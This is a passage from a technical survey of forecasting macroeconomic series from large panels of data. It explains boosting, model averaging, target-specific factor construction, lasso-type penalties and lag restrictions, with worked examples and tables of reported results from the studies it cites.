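Boosting builds a regression gradually, so it can search many candidates without evaluating every combination. Bai and Ng apply it to regressions with factors and own lags. The basic procedure is:

1. Start with the target's mean as the forecast, and subtract it from the target to get the residual.
2. Regress the residual on each candidate separately.
3. Take the candidate that fits best, and add a fraction ν of its fitted value to the forecast.
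4. Recalculate the residual and return to step 2.
5. After many rounds, use the forecast from the round with the lowest value of an information criterion.

With 18 candidates and 100 rounds, boosting takes 1,800 small regressions, while comparing every subset takes 262,144, most of them larger. Boosting also doesn't depend on the order of the factors, so it can choose the fourth without the first three.

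Suppose there are three candidates: this month's value of one factor, f₁(t), last month's value, f₁(t−1), and this month's value of another factor, f₂(t). All three and the target have mean 0 and variance 1. The two values of f₁ have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with f₂. Their correlations with the target are 0.5 and 0.4, and that of f₂ is 0.3. With ν = 0.5, the slopes from regressing the residual on each candidate are:

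| | f₁(t) | f₁(t−1) | f₂(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before round 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After round 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After round 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In round 1, f₁(t) fits best, so the forecast becomes half its fitted value, 0.25f₁(t). Removing this from the target also halves the slope on f₁(t−1), because the two are correlated. Now f₂(t) fits best, and round 2 adds half of its fitted value. The forecast is then

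0.25f₁(t) + 0.15f₂(t)

and the residual variance has fallen from 1 to 0.81 and then to 0.75. Round 3 would return to f₁(t). If the rounds continued forever, the coefficients would reach their least-squares values of 0.5 and 0.3. Boosting never picks f₁(t−1), whose correlation with the target comes entirely from f₁(t).

Stopping early therefore shrinks the coefficients as well as selecting predictors. The criterion can't count each chosen predictor as a full coefficient, because boosting has only partly fitted it. If the candidates are uncorrelated, a predictor picked n times counts as 1 − (1−ν)ⁿ of a coefficient. In the example, with 463 rows and the BIC's penalty, the criterion is lowest after eleven rounds, when the coefficients are 0.49 and 0.29. Shrinkage matters little here because the signal is strong and there are only three candidates. Bai and Ng propose a stopping rule that accounts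 for the error in estimated factors to avoid overfitting.

Boosting can handle lags in two ways. Component-wise boosting treats each lag as a separate candidate. Block-wise boosting treats a variable and all its lags as one candidate, so each round regresses the residual on the whole block. Blocks work better when the lags matter in combination. For example, suppose the target depends on the change in a factor, 0.5[f(t) − f(t−1)], where the factor and target both have unit variance and the factor's correlation with its previous value is 0.8. Each value alone explains 1 percent of the target's variance, but together they explain 10 percent. Component-wise boosting would find this pattern slowly and might stop before finding it. If only one lag matters, however, block-wise boosting estimates unnecessary coefficients on the others.

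In Bai and Ng's simulations, some form of boosting performed well for each type of data, but the best form depended on how they generated the data. When they forecast four economic variables, some form of boosting beat the standard factor forecasts and did far better than an autoregression. This comparison somewhat overstates boosting's advantage, because a forecaster would have had to choose the form in advance. For some targets, applying boosting directly to the individual series worked better than applying it to the factors.

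### Averaging instead of selecting

Selecting a single model can make forecasts unstable. If two models have nearly the same score, a small data revision can change which one is selected and noticeably change the forecast. In *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, Cheng and Hansen (2015) instead take a weighted average of the forecasts from all the candidate models, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

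For one-month-ahead forecasts, they choose the weights w₁, w₂, … that minimise the Mallows criterion:

average squared residual of the combined forecast + (2σ̂²/T) × Σ w(m)K(m)

K(m) is the number of coefficients in model m, and σ̂² comes from a large model. The penalty depends on the weighted average number of coefficients, so a large model with a small weight adds little to the penalty.

Suppose there are two models, and the larger adds predictors to the smaller. Let F be the reduction in the sum of squared residuals per added coefficient, divided by σ̂². The averaging weight on the larger model is 1 − 1/F if F exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting a single model by the same criterion would mean choosing the larger whenever F exceeds 2. If revised data raised F from 1.9 to 2.1, selection would switch from the smaller model to the larger, but averaging would raise the larger model's weight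 only from 0.47 to 0.52.

The Mallows penalty is wrong when errors are correlated, as they are with overlapping targets, so Cheng and Hansen use leave-h-out cross-validation for longer horizons. At a 12-month horizon, the target for the June 2000 row is growth from June 2000 to June 2001. The targets for every row from July 1999 to May 2001 share at least one month with it. If those rows stayed in the regression, the coefficients would partly fit the surprises in the target being predicted, and large models would look more accurate than they are. The method therefore omits the row being predicted and the h−1 rows on either side, 23 rows in total. A real forecast can't use overlapping targets either. The forecaster calculates prediction errors this way for every model and row, then chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error of the combination.

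Cheng and Hansen prove that neither criterion needs correcting for estimation error in the factors. As N and T grow, each gives an approximately unbiased estimate of the combined forecast's mean squared error, whichever grows faster. Estimation error makes the forecasts worse, but it raises the criterion by the same amount, so the criterion remains a fair guide to forecast accuracy. This result does not contradict Groen and Kapetanios, who aim instead to identify the relevant factors. The proof assumes that the factors are strong and that their number is known, and it does not show that the resulting weights are optimal.

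Their simulations used a panel of 100 series over 100 periods, with four factors, of which only the second and fourth affected the target. Leave-h-out averaging had the lowest forecast error in nearly every case, followed by Mallows averaging. Its advantage was greatest at long horizons with strongly correlated errors. In one such case, at eight periods ahead, its mean squared error was 20 percent below that of least squares with all the predictors, about 10 percent below that of selection by the BIC or cross-validation, and 3 percent below that of Mallows averaging. Equal weighting worked well with some sets of candidate models and badly with others.

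The gains were smaller on real data. Cheng and Hansen forecast 143 quarterly US series, using data from 1960 to 2008 and a rolling window of 100 quarters. Every model had four lags of the target series and between 0 and 50 factors, added in order of the panel variance they explain. For each method, the table shows the median across series of the mean squared error relative to the benchmark, a regression with five factors.

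| Method | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-h-out averaging | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Leave-one-out averaging | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mallows averaging | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Equal weights | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Weights based on the BIC | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Least squares with all the factors | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Averaging avoided most of the loss of accuracy from including up to 50 factors, but it barely improved on using five. Leave-h-out averaging did best at the four-quarter horizon, where it reduced the squared error by at least 3 percent for half the series and at least 7 percent for a quarter of them. Windows of 75 and 125 quarters gave similar results.

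## Building factors for a particular target

Ordinary principal components don't depend on the target, so a forecaster gets the same factors for next month's inflation as for employment growth over the next two years, and only the regression coefficients differ. Choosing among these factors works well only if a few of them contain most of the useful information. *Revisiting Useful Approaches to Data-Rich Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a New York Fed staff report, suggests that factor models sometimes forecast less accurately than other methods, such as regressions that shrink the coefficients of all the individual series, because those methods use the target when they compress the panel.

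Forecasters can also use the target to choose which series to extract the factors from or how much weight to give each series. They then need new factors for every target and horizon.

### Choosing the series first

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Time Series Using Targeted Predictors*, propose extracting factors only from series that help to predict the target. Their simplest version works as follows:

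1. For each series, regress the target h months ahead on that series and four own lags.
2. Keep the series if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold, such as 1.65, in absolute value.
3. Extract principal components from the series that remain.
4. Choose factors and lags with the BIC, and forecast as usual.

The target's own lags belong in step 1 because the final regression will include them. The price of clothing, for example, may predict inflation only because it resembles current inflation, which the lags already include.

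Testing one series at a time can select many near-duplicates. Bai and Ng's alternative ranks the series by least-angle regression, which takes account of the series already chosen:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero, so that the residual is the target itself.
2. Find the series most correlated with the residual, and gradually move its coefficient away from zero.
3. When another series becomes equally correlated with the residual, add it, and move both coefficients so that the two correlations shrink together.
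4. Continue in this way. The order in which the series enter is their ranking.

Suppose industrial production, manufacturing output and building permits have correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with the target. Production and manufacturing have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with permits. Production enters first. When its coefficient reaches 0.2, its correlation with the residual has fallen to 0.3 and manufacturing's has fallen to 0.24. The correlation for permits is still 0.3, so permits enter next, ahead of manufacturing.

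Bai and Ng extract factors from the first 30 series in this ranking. An information criterion would have kept only about 2 on average at a 1-month horizon and 15 at 24 months, too few to average out the idiosyncratic noise. They also add a penalty on squared coefficients, which makes it easier for correlated series to enter together.

They tested these methods on US consumer price inflation, using 132 monthly series from 1960 to 2003 and forecasts starting in 1970. They chose the series again each month from past data. The table shows mean squared errors relative to an autoregression with four lags.

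| Horizon | All 132 series | Series with a t-statistic above 1.65 | Average number kept by the t-test | Best 30 series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.973 | 0.928 | 58 | 0.937 |
| 6 months | 0.653 | 0.666 | 76 | 0.609 |
| 12 months | 0.597 | 0.646 | 81 | 0.570 |
| 24 months | 0.492 | 0.535 | 80 | 0.464 |

Factors from the best 30 series reduced the squared error by 4 to 7 percent at every horizon. Choosing the series by t-test helped only at one month. Bai and Ng also added the square of each series to the candidates for the best 30. This lowered the 12-month figure to 0.517 but made the forecasts worse at 1 and 24 months.

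The t-test kept more series at longer horizons, which Bai and Ng interpret as more series having predictive power. Overlapping targets may explain part of the increase, because they inflate ordinary t-statistics and Bai and Ng describe no correction. At a 12-month horizon, a series with no predictive power and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9 would pass the 1.65 threshold about 56 percent of the time, instead of 10 percent.

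The selected series also changed with the horizon. At one month, interest rates passed the t-test most often. At twelve months, the real money supply, housing starts and employment were among the leading series, and interest rates ranked below fiftieth. At the one-month horizon, the average number of series passing the 1.65 threshold rose from 32 in the 1970s to 74 in the 1990s. This rise does not necessarily reflect a change in the economy, because the estimation sample grew over time, and a steady predictor's t-statistic grows with the sample.

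Bai and Ng also forecast four other series 12 months ahead, and tried entering the five highest-ranked series directly instead of extracting factors:

| Target | Factors from all 132 | Factors from best 30 | Best 5 series, no factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation | 0.597 | 0.570 | 0.592 |
| Personal income | 0.817 | 0.743 | 0.719 |
| Retail sales | 0.726 | 0.765 | 0.685 |
| Industrial production | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.648 |
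| Employment | 0.696 | 0.609 | 0.759 |

For personal income and retail sales, five series were enough, and extracting factors from 30 gave slightly worse forecasts. Forecasting industrial production and employment required factors, but the gains from targeting came in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, using the best 30 series instead of all of them raised the relative error from 1.06 to 1.42 for industrial production and from 0.95 to 1.15 for employment.

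*Revisiting Targeted Factors* (Fosten, 2017) reported more favourable results for 12-month forecasts of six US series from 1984 to 2009, using a panel of 144 series. Factors built from the best 30 series beat ordinary factors for all six targets. The relative error fell from 1.10 to 0.84 for consumer prices and from 1.01 to 0.77 for employment. For employment, industrial production and share prices, however, a formal comparison could not rule out the plain autoregression as one of the best methods.

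Fosten also points out that simply keeping or dropping a series discards information about how well it predicts and ignores how noisy it is. One of his versions keeps the best 30 series but gives less weight to those whose idiosyncratic components are correlated with those of other series, as Boivin and Ng had done for whole panels. This version beat the autoregression for all six targets, while weighting the 30 series equally beat it for five. Fosten cites studies of other countries in which targeting improved forecasts of German and New Zealand GDP but not of Dutch GDP and inflation.

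### The three-pass regression filter

In *The Three-Pass Regression Filter*, Kelly and Pruitt (2011) argue against dropping any series. A factor irrelevant to the target may move every series in the panel, so no selection of series can avoid it. A smaller panel also averages out less noise. Their method keeps every series but builds factors from the part of each series' movement related to the target.

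It needs one or more proxies, which are observed series that depend on the relevant factors. If only one factor matters, the target itself can be the proxy. The three passes are:

1. For each series, run a regression over time of the series on the proxies. The slopes measure the series' sensitivity to the relevant factors.
2. For each month, run a regression across the N series of their values on their sensitivities. The slopes are that month's factor estimates.
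3. Regress the target h months ahead on these factors, and insert their latest values to get the forecast.

The second pass works because a rise in the factor lifts sensitive series more than insensitive ones. Suppose three series have sensitivities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and their values this month are −0.1, 0.6 and 1.1. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 1.2, which is the estimate of the factor for this month. The sensitivities stand in for the loadings, which the forecaster does not know.

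Irrelevant factors drop out in two stages. If they are uncorrelated with the proxy, they do not affect the sensitivities in a long sample. If their loadings are also unrelated to the sensitivities across series, their effects cancel in the second pass in a large panel. This holds even if an irrelevant factor accounts for most of the panel's variance, the situation in which Boivin and Ng's one-factor forecasts failed.

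Kelly and Pruitt prove that the filter's forecast approaches the one based on the true relevant factors as N and T grow. The forecaster has to specify only the number of relevant factors, not the number in the whole panel. If there are several relevant factors, the proxies together have to reflect all of them. Economic theory may suggest proxies, or the forecaster can generate them automatically, using the target as the first proxy and the remaining forecast error as each subsequent one. Partial least squares, an older method from statistics, is a special case of the filter.

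Missing data cause little difficulty for the three-pass regression filter, because each regression can use whatever observations are available. In Kelly and Pruitt's tests on quarterly US data, the filter significantly improved on autoregressive forecasts of key macroeconomic series. *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter* (Jat and Padha, 2024) extends the method to nonlinear relationships.

### Scaling each series by its predictive power

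Another way to keep all the series is to change their variances before extracting factors. In 2022, Dashan Huang and four co-authors proposed rescaling the standardised series according to their predictive power, a method they call scaled principal components:

1. Regress the target h months ahead on each standardised series separately.
2. Multiply each series by its slope.
3. Extract principal components from the rescaled panel, without standardising it again.
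4. Regress the target on these components.

In the earlier three-series example, the first ordinary component weighted output, employment and housing in the ratio 3:3:2. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and the slopes are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Scaling changes the weights on the original series to roughly 1:1:2 and raises the share of the target's variance that the factor explains from 16 percent to 20 percent. A regression on all three series could explain 20.3 percent.

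Scaling also reduces the influence of useless series, which can help with weak factors. With 463 independent rows, the slope on a useless series is typically about 1/√463, so the scaled series has a variance of about 0.002. A series whose correlation with the target is 0.3 has a variance of 0.09 after scaling, over forty times as much.

In *Supervised Dynamic PCA*, Gao and Tsay (2023) derive how much supervision can help. For ordinary principal components, the part of the factor error that comes from estimating the weights is of order N^(1−α)/T, where α is the strength of the factor. Supervision reduces this to 1/T + N^(1−α)/T². With 126 series, 120 months and α = ½, and ignoring constants, it falls from 0.094 to 0.009. Supervision does not change the noise that remains after averaging over the series. The proof assumes that the idiosyncratic noise is independent across series and months,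 which is rarely true of macroeconomic panels.

### Compressing the lags

Scaled principal components use only the current value of each series. Gao and Tsay add lags by changing the first two steps. They regress the target on the current value and lags of one series, then replace that series with the fitted value. With three monthly values, the new series is

x̂ᵢ(t) = γᵢ₀xᵢ(t) + γᵢ₁xᵢ(t−1) + γᵢ₂xᵢ(t−2)

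where the γ's are the estimated slopes. They then extract principal components from the fitted series and regress the target on them. If the regressions use no lags, the method reduces to scaled principal components.

With 123 predictors, this turns 369 monthly values into 123 fitted series, one per predictor. Stacking would extract factors from all 369 without considering the target. This method gives each predictor its own pattern of lags, and the final regression still needs only one coefficient per factor. The variance of each fitted series, as a fraction of the target's variance, equals the R² of its regression, so the fitted series for a predictor that explains 10 percent of the target's variance has ten times the variance of one for a predictor that explains 1 percent.

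This can matter a lot when the target depends on a combination of lags. If the target depends on the change in a series, as in the boosting example, scaled principal components can give that series almost no weight, while Gao and Tsay's method would give it substantial weight.

One weakness is that the first regressions omit lags of the target variable, unlike Bai and Ng's. When Gao and Tsay forecast consumer prices, the first factor mostly reflected other price series. Such a factor may add little to a regression that already includes recent inflation.

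Gao and Tsay tested the method on 123 FRED-MD series from July 1962 to December 2019, forecasting roughly the last eleven years. The table, calculated from their rounded figures, gives one-month-ahead mean squared errors relative to those of an autoregression with two lags. Each entry uses the number of factors that turned out best, and entries for their method also use the number of lags that turned out best.

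| Target | Ordinary components with lags | Scaled components | Gao and Tsay's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Picking the best result afterwards favours Gao and Tsay's method, which had fifteen versions for each target, while each of the others had three.

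At longer horizons, some forecasts failed badly. Five months ahead, most versions had a root mean squared error for unemployment of 4 to 5, compared with 2.07 for the autoregression. Selecting among the factors with the lasso, which can set coefficients to zero, reduced the error to 1.92. Gao and Tsay suggest that the regressions had too many factors. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest error, 10.0 at four months, came from a version with a single factor. The test period began around the 2008 financial crisis, so an extreme value in one heavily weighted series may have been responsible.

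### Screening, scaling and selecting

Tu and Gao (2025), in *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting*, combine several of these ideas. They drop the series least related to the target, scale the rest, extract principal components and use the lasso to choose among them. One version uses only current values, and another uses lags in both the screening and the scaling. A third version uses the lasso to choose from both sets of factors.

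The best number of series to drop depends on the strength of the relevant factors. In simulations with 500 series, 100 periods and four strong factors, three of which affected the target, the method identified the right factors 55 percent of the time without screening and 81 percent of the time with only the top tenth of the series. When the relevant factors were weak and the irrelevant one was strong, the success rate was 32 percent with half the series and only 17 percent with a tenth, because strict screening removed some of the weak signals. For real data, Tu and Gao suggest choosing the proportion by cross-validation on past forecasts.

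They then forecast four Chinese series from July 2013 to December 2019, using 54 predictors. The table shows one-month-ahead root mean squared errors when each set of factors had 10 or 30 components. The lasso selected the factors in every case.

| Target | Ordinary, 10 | Combined version, 10 | Ordinary, 30 | Combined version, 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share returns | 0.689 | 0.625 | 0.684 | 0.612 |
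| Share volatility | 0.775 | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.812 |
| Consumer prices | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.749 | 0.690 |
| Producer prices | 0.554 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.536 |

The combined version clearly improved the forecasts of share returns and consumer prices. For producer prices, its advantage disappeared when the lasso could choose from 30 ordinary components, which suggests that the useful information had been in the later components. Volatility was an exception because its own past value was by far the best predictor. Tu and Gao think that scaling the other series may only have amplified their noise.

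Screening can also leave too few series to estimate a factor. A selection method that avoids duplicates will keep only one or two of the series that share a factor, although averaging all of them would measure the factor better. *Time Series Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2024) addresses this with a procedure called peeling, which selects a small group of predictors, removes them from the candidates, and repeats the selection with the original target. After several rounds, it pools the groups and applies Gao and Tsay's method.

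In one simulation with 1,000 series and 200 periods, the root mean squared error was 1.99 without screening, 2.44 with ordinary screening and 1.89 with peeling. Among the methods tested on FRED-MD data, peeling gave the most accurate one-month forecasts of industrial production, unemployment and consumer prices, but not of manufacturing and trade sales.

### Using the same data twice

All these methods use the target twice, first to build the factors and then to estimate their coefficients. A predictor that happened to move with the target in the past gets more weight in the factor, so the factor appears to predict the target well.

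The effect can be large even with no real signal. Suppose a panel has N = 126 independent series, all unrelated to the target, and R = 463 independent rows. An ordinary principal component would explain about 0.2 percent of the target's in-sample variance by chance. A single factor from the three-pass filter, with the target as proxy, would explain about N/(N+R), or 21 percent. On new data it would explain nothing, and using it would raise the mean squared forecast error by about 17 percent. The figures would be smaller in a real panel because the series move together, which leaves fewer independent ways to fit the target by chance.

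Standard model selection does not detect this. The BIC penalizes the factor as a single coefficient, although its weights depend on 126 estimated slopes. Ordinary t-statistics on the factor are too large for the same reason.

The problem is less severe when only screening uses the target, because principal components then weight the selected series by how they move together. But some useless series still pass the screen by chance. With 132 such series and no overlap between targets, a threshold of 1.65 would keep about 13.

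A fair out-of-sample test repeats the screening and scaling for every forecast, using only outcomes known at the time, and cross-validation has to repeat them each time it leaves out data. If the forecaster screens the series once on the full sample and then cross-validates only the final regression, the left-out months have already influenced the factors, and the estimated forecast error will be too low.

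## Adding individual predictors and their lags to the factors

A factor condenses many series into one number a month, so it loses most of what is specific to any one series, even when the forecaster has built it for a particular target. The lost information is sometimes useful for forecasting. For example, building permits rise and fall with the rest of the economy, but a rise that the rest of the economy does not explain may still predict construction jobs. To use this information, the forecaster adds individual series and their lags to a regression that already contains factors and lags of the target.

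The difficulty is again the number of coefficients. Including twelve monthly values of each of 128 series, for example, adds 1,536 coefficients. *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (2026) estimates the effects of US monetary policy using 1,464 control variables (12 lags of 122 FRED-MD series) and 468 months of data.

The usual remedy is to penalise the individual terms. The forecaster chooses all the coefficients together to minimise

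(1/(2R)) Σₜ [y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h)]² + λ Σₛ Σᵢ |dₛᵢ|

Here ŷ(t+h) is the fitted value from the whole regression, dₛᵢ is the coefficient on series s lagged i months, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty does not apply to the coefficients on the factors and own lags, because these variables are few and the forecaster expects them to matter.

### Lasso, ridge and elastic net

A penalty on absolute values is called the lasso. Its effect is easiest to see when the predictors have unit variance and are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest of the regression. The problem then splits into a separate one for each coefficient, which is to choose d to minimise

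½(d − d̂)² + λ|d|

where d̂ is the least-squares estimate. If d̂ is larger than λ, the minimum is at d̂ − λ. If d̂ is between −λ and λ, moving d away from zero adds more to the penalty than it takes off the squared error, so the minimum is exactly zero. With λ = 0.10, estimates of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.04 become 0.20, 0.02 and 0.

Ridge regression replaces λ|d| with ½λd², which gives d̂/(1+λ). It shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion and sets none to zero. The elastic net uses both penalties. It gives (d̂ − λ₁)/(1 + λ₂) for estimates above λ₁ and zero for smaller ones. The penalties in this table all reduce the largest estimate to 0.20:

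| Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.10 | Ridge, λ = 0.50 | Elastic net, λ₁ = 0.05, λ₂ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The lasso works best when only a few series help predict the target, and ridge works best when many series each help a little. Stevanović used all three methods to forecast inflation. For the lasso and ridge, he used a grid of 500 penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10.

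Choosing λ involves a compromise. With 463 independent rows and a target variance of 1, a threshold of 0.10 would select about 4 of 128 irrelevant series. A threshold of 0.15 would usually exclude them all, but it would also drop the predictor with a coefficient of 0.12 and halve the coefficient of 0.30. According to *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review of these methods, the best penalty for prediction is smaller than the best one for identifying the right predictors. A lasso tuned for forecasting will therefore tend to keep some irrelevant series along with the relevant ones. The review suggests using the lasso as a filter, then running a second regression on the series that remain.

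Selecting fewer predictors does not necessarily improve forecasts. In a test on FRED-MD data in *Forward Regression via Gram-Schmidt Orthogonalization for Ultra-High Dimensional Linear Models* (2025), the lasso kept 42 variables on average. The adaptive lasso, which penalises a coefficient more heavily when its initial estimate is small, kept 27 and gave the least accurate forecasts of the methods compared.

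### Why the lasso is erratic with correlated predictors

Suppose the panel contains the same series twice, and its total coefficient should be 0.2. The lasso penalty is the same whether one copy gets 0.2 and the other nothing, or each gets 0.1, so the lasso doesn't determine how to split the coefficient. The ridge penalty depends on the sum of squared coefficients, which is 0.04 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so ridge splits the coefficient equally. The elastic net keeps closely related predictors together by adding some ridge penalty to the lasso penalty.

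When two series are nearly identical, which one the lasso selects depends on chance. Suppose the target depends on one series with a coefficient of 0.3, and a second series has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.95 with the first. In a sample of 463 independent observations, the second series will have the higher correlation with the target about one time in seven, and the lasso will then select it first. If the correlation between the two series is 0.99, this happens nearly a third of the time. A few months of new data can therefore change which series the lasso selects. The forecast may barely change, because the two series are almost interchangeable, but the selection is a poor guide to what drives the target.

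A more serious problem arises when a useless series is correlated with several useful ones. Suppose two uncorrelated series each have a coefficient of 0.3, and a third, useless series has a correlation of 0.6 with both. The useless series has a correlation of 0.6×0.3 + 0.6×0.3 = 0.36 with the target, compared with 0.30 for each useful series. The lasso picks the useless series first, and more data will not correct the mistake.

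The general rule is called the irrepresentable condition. For the lasso to select the right set of series reliably in large samples, a regression of each useless series on all the useful ones must have coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1. In the example, they sum to 1.2. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) notes that highly correlated variables can easily violate the condition.

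Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, illustrate the problem with simulated data sets of 100 observations and 200 predictors, ten of them useful. Every pair of predictors had the same correlation, which they raised from 0 to 0.95. At high correlations, useless predictors entered the model early, and recovering the right ten was unlikely. The irrepresentable condition holds in this design, but only just, since the total is 0.91 when the correlation is 0.5 and 0.99 when it is 0.9, against a limit of 1. The elastic net had similar trouble.

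One solution is to remove the common factors before applying the lasso. If every standardized series has a loading of 0.9 on a single unit-variance factor and the idiosyncratic components are independent, any two series have a correlation of 0.81. Subtracting the common component from each series leaves only the idiosyncratic components, which are uncorrelated, so the lasso can choose among them without selecting one as a proxy for another.

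Macroeconomic series move together enough for this to matter. Dijk and Cho (2026), in *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional time series*, drew random subsets of 5 to 108 US series and calculated the largest eigenvalue of each subset's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue grew roughly in proportion to the number of series, as it would if common factors affected most of them. But the idiosyncratic components of closely related series are often correlated too, as Boivin and Ng found, so the lasso's choice among them can still be erratic.

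### A model with both factors and individual series

Fan, Ke and Wang assume that a few individual series determine the target, and use factors only to make those series easier to find. Fan, Lou and Yu (2022), in *Are Latent Factor Regression and Sparse Regression Adequate?*, let the factors have effects of their own. Their model is

x = Bf + u

y = f′γ + u′β + ε

The first equation is the usual factor model, where B contains the loadings and u the idiosyncratic components. In the second, γ contains the coefficients on the factors and β contains the coefficients on the idiosyncratic components. Few entries of β are nonzero.

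If β is zero, only the factors matter, and the model is an ordinary factor regression. Pure sparse regression is also a special case. It assumes y = x′β + ε, and substituting for x gives

y = (Bf + u)′β + ε = f′(B′β) + u′β + ε

so sparse regression is the combined model with the restriction γ = B′β. For example, suppose building permits have a loading of 0.6 on a single factor and are the only series that matters, with a coefficient of 0.5. Then y = 0.5(0.6f + u) + ε = 0.3f + 0.5u + ε, and the factor's coefficient has to be 0.3. If its true coefficient is 0.7, the economy-wide movement affects the target by 0.4 more than permits alone can account for. Rewriting the model as y = f′φ + x′β + ε, with φ = γ − B′β, isolates this extra effect.

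Estimation takes four steps:

1. Standardise the series, extract the factors by principal components, and subtract each series' estimated common component to get û.
2. Regress the target on the factors by least squares, and keep the residuals.
3. Regress these residuals on û with the lasso, choosing λ by cross-validation.
4. Combine the factor coefficients from step 2 and the lasso coefficients from step 3 with the latest values of the factors and û to get the forecast.

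Steps 2 and 3 give the same estimates as estimating everything at once, because û is exactly uncorrelated with the estimated factors within the sample. Own lags can be correlated with the factors, so a forecaster who includes them has to estimate all the coefficients together. Extreme values can distort both the factors and the lasso, so Dijk and Cho cap them before extracting the factors.

The appeal of this approach is that many candidates cost relatively little if few of them matter. When the factors are strong and estimated accurately, Fan, Lou and Yu's bound on the squared error of the lasso coefficients is of order

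(number of useful terms) × ln(number of candidates)/T

Going from 128 candidates to 1,536 multiplies the number of coefficients by 12 but its logarithm by only 1.5. The bound assumes that only a few terms are useful and that the observations are independent.

Fan, Lou and Yu applied the model to FRED-MD, with housing starts in the Northeast and the five-year Treasury yield as targets. They used a rolling window of 90 months and left out the years around the 2008 financial crisis. The table shows the out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to that of a forecast using the window's average.

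| Target and period | Factors only | Lasso only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing starts, 1992–2007 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Treasury yield, 1992–2007 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Housing starts, 2010–2020 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Treasury yield, 2010–2020 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The combined model was the most accurate in all four cases, but the comparison used predictors from the same month as the target, so it doesn't measure forecast accuracy. The model could use Treasury yields at other maturities to estimate the five-year yield, and national housing starts to estimate those in the Northeast, so individual series were bound to do well. Formal tests against the combined model rejected the factor regression in all four cases and the sparse regression in three, but these tests also use same-month data and assume independent observations.

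Genuine one-month-ahead forecasts were less encouraging. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025) forecasts industrial production growth from 2000 to 2019, using 122 series and eight factors. Adding a lasso-estimated model of how the idiosyncratic components depend on their own and each other's past values did not improve on the factors alone. A version that used an estimated network to restrict which series could affect each other reduced the average squared error. Individual series may therefore contain extra information that the lasso misses when any series can affect any other.

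### Keeping lags under control

The ordinary lasso treats each lag as a separate predictor, so it might keep a series' values from two and seven months ago and drop all the others, which rarely makes economic sense. It can also miss a series whose effect is spread over many months, because each lag's coefficient is small.

A group penalty treats a series and all its lags as a unit. It replaces the sum of absolute coefficients with

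λ Σₛ √(dₛ₀² + dₛ₁² + … )

so the penalty on each series depends on the overall size of its coefficients. With uncorrelated predictors, the group lasso calculates this size from the least-squares estimates, drops the whole series if it is below λ, and otherwise shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion.

Suppose a series has four monthly values, each with an estimate of 0.08. A lasso with a threshold of 0.10 would drop all four. Their combined size is √(4 × 0.08²) = 0.16, so a group lasso with a threshold of 0.12 would keep all four but shrink each estimate to 0.02. If another series has one estimate of 0.11 and three of zero, the lasso would keep the first value, but the group lasso would drop the whole series. The group threshold has to be higher because the combined size of several useless estimates is larger than that of one.

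The sparse-group lasso uses both penalties. It can drop a whole series, or keep the series and drop some of its lags.

Another way to handle lags is to restrict their coefficients to a smooth curve. This is the idea behind MIDAS, short for mixed-data sampling, which econometricians developed to predict quarterly or monthly targets from weekly or daily data. With 12 monthly values of a series, for example, the coefficient on the value from i months ago might be

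dᵢ = θ₀w₀(i) + θ₁w₁(i) + θ₂w₂(i)

where the w's are fixed polynomials: a constant, a straight line and a parabola. The forecaster estimates only the three θ's. Substituting this into the regression gives

Σᵢ dᵢx(t−i) = θ₀ Σᵢ w₀(i)x(t−i) + θ₁ Σᵢ w₁(i)x(t−i) + θ₂ Σᵢ w₂(i)x(t−i)

so the forecaster can calculate three weighted sums of the series in advance and use them as ordinary predictors. The first sum measures the series' average level over the year, the second whether recent values are higher than older ones, and the third whether the middle of the year differs from the two ends.

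With 128 series, this reduces the number of coefficients from 1,536 to 384. That is still too many for least squares, so forecasters usually combine the polynomials with a group penalty, which keeps or drops a series' three weighted sums together. A smooth curve also fits some lag patterns badly, such as an effect that appears only after exactly three months.

### Nowcasting GDP

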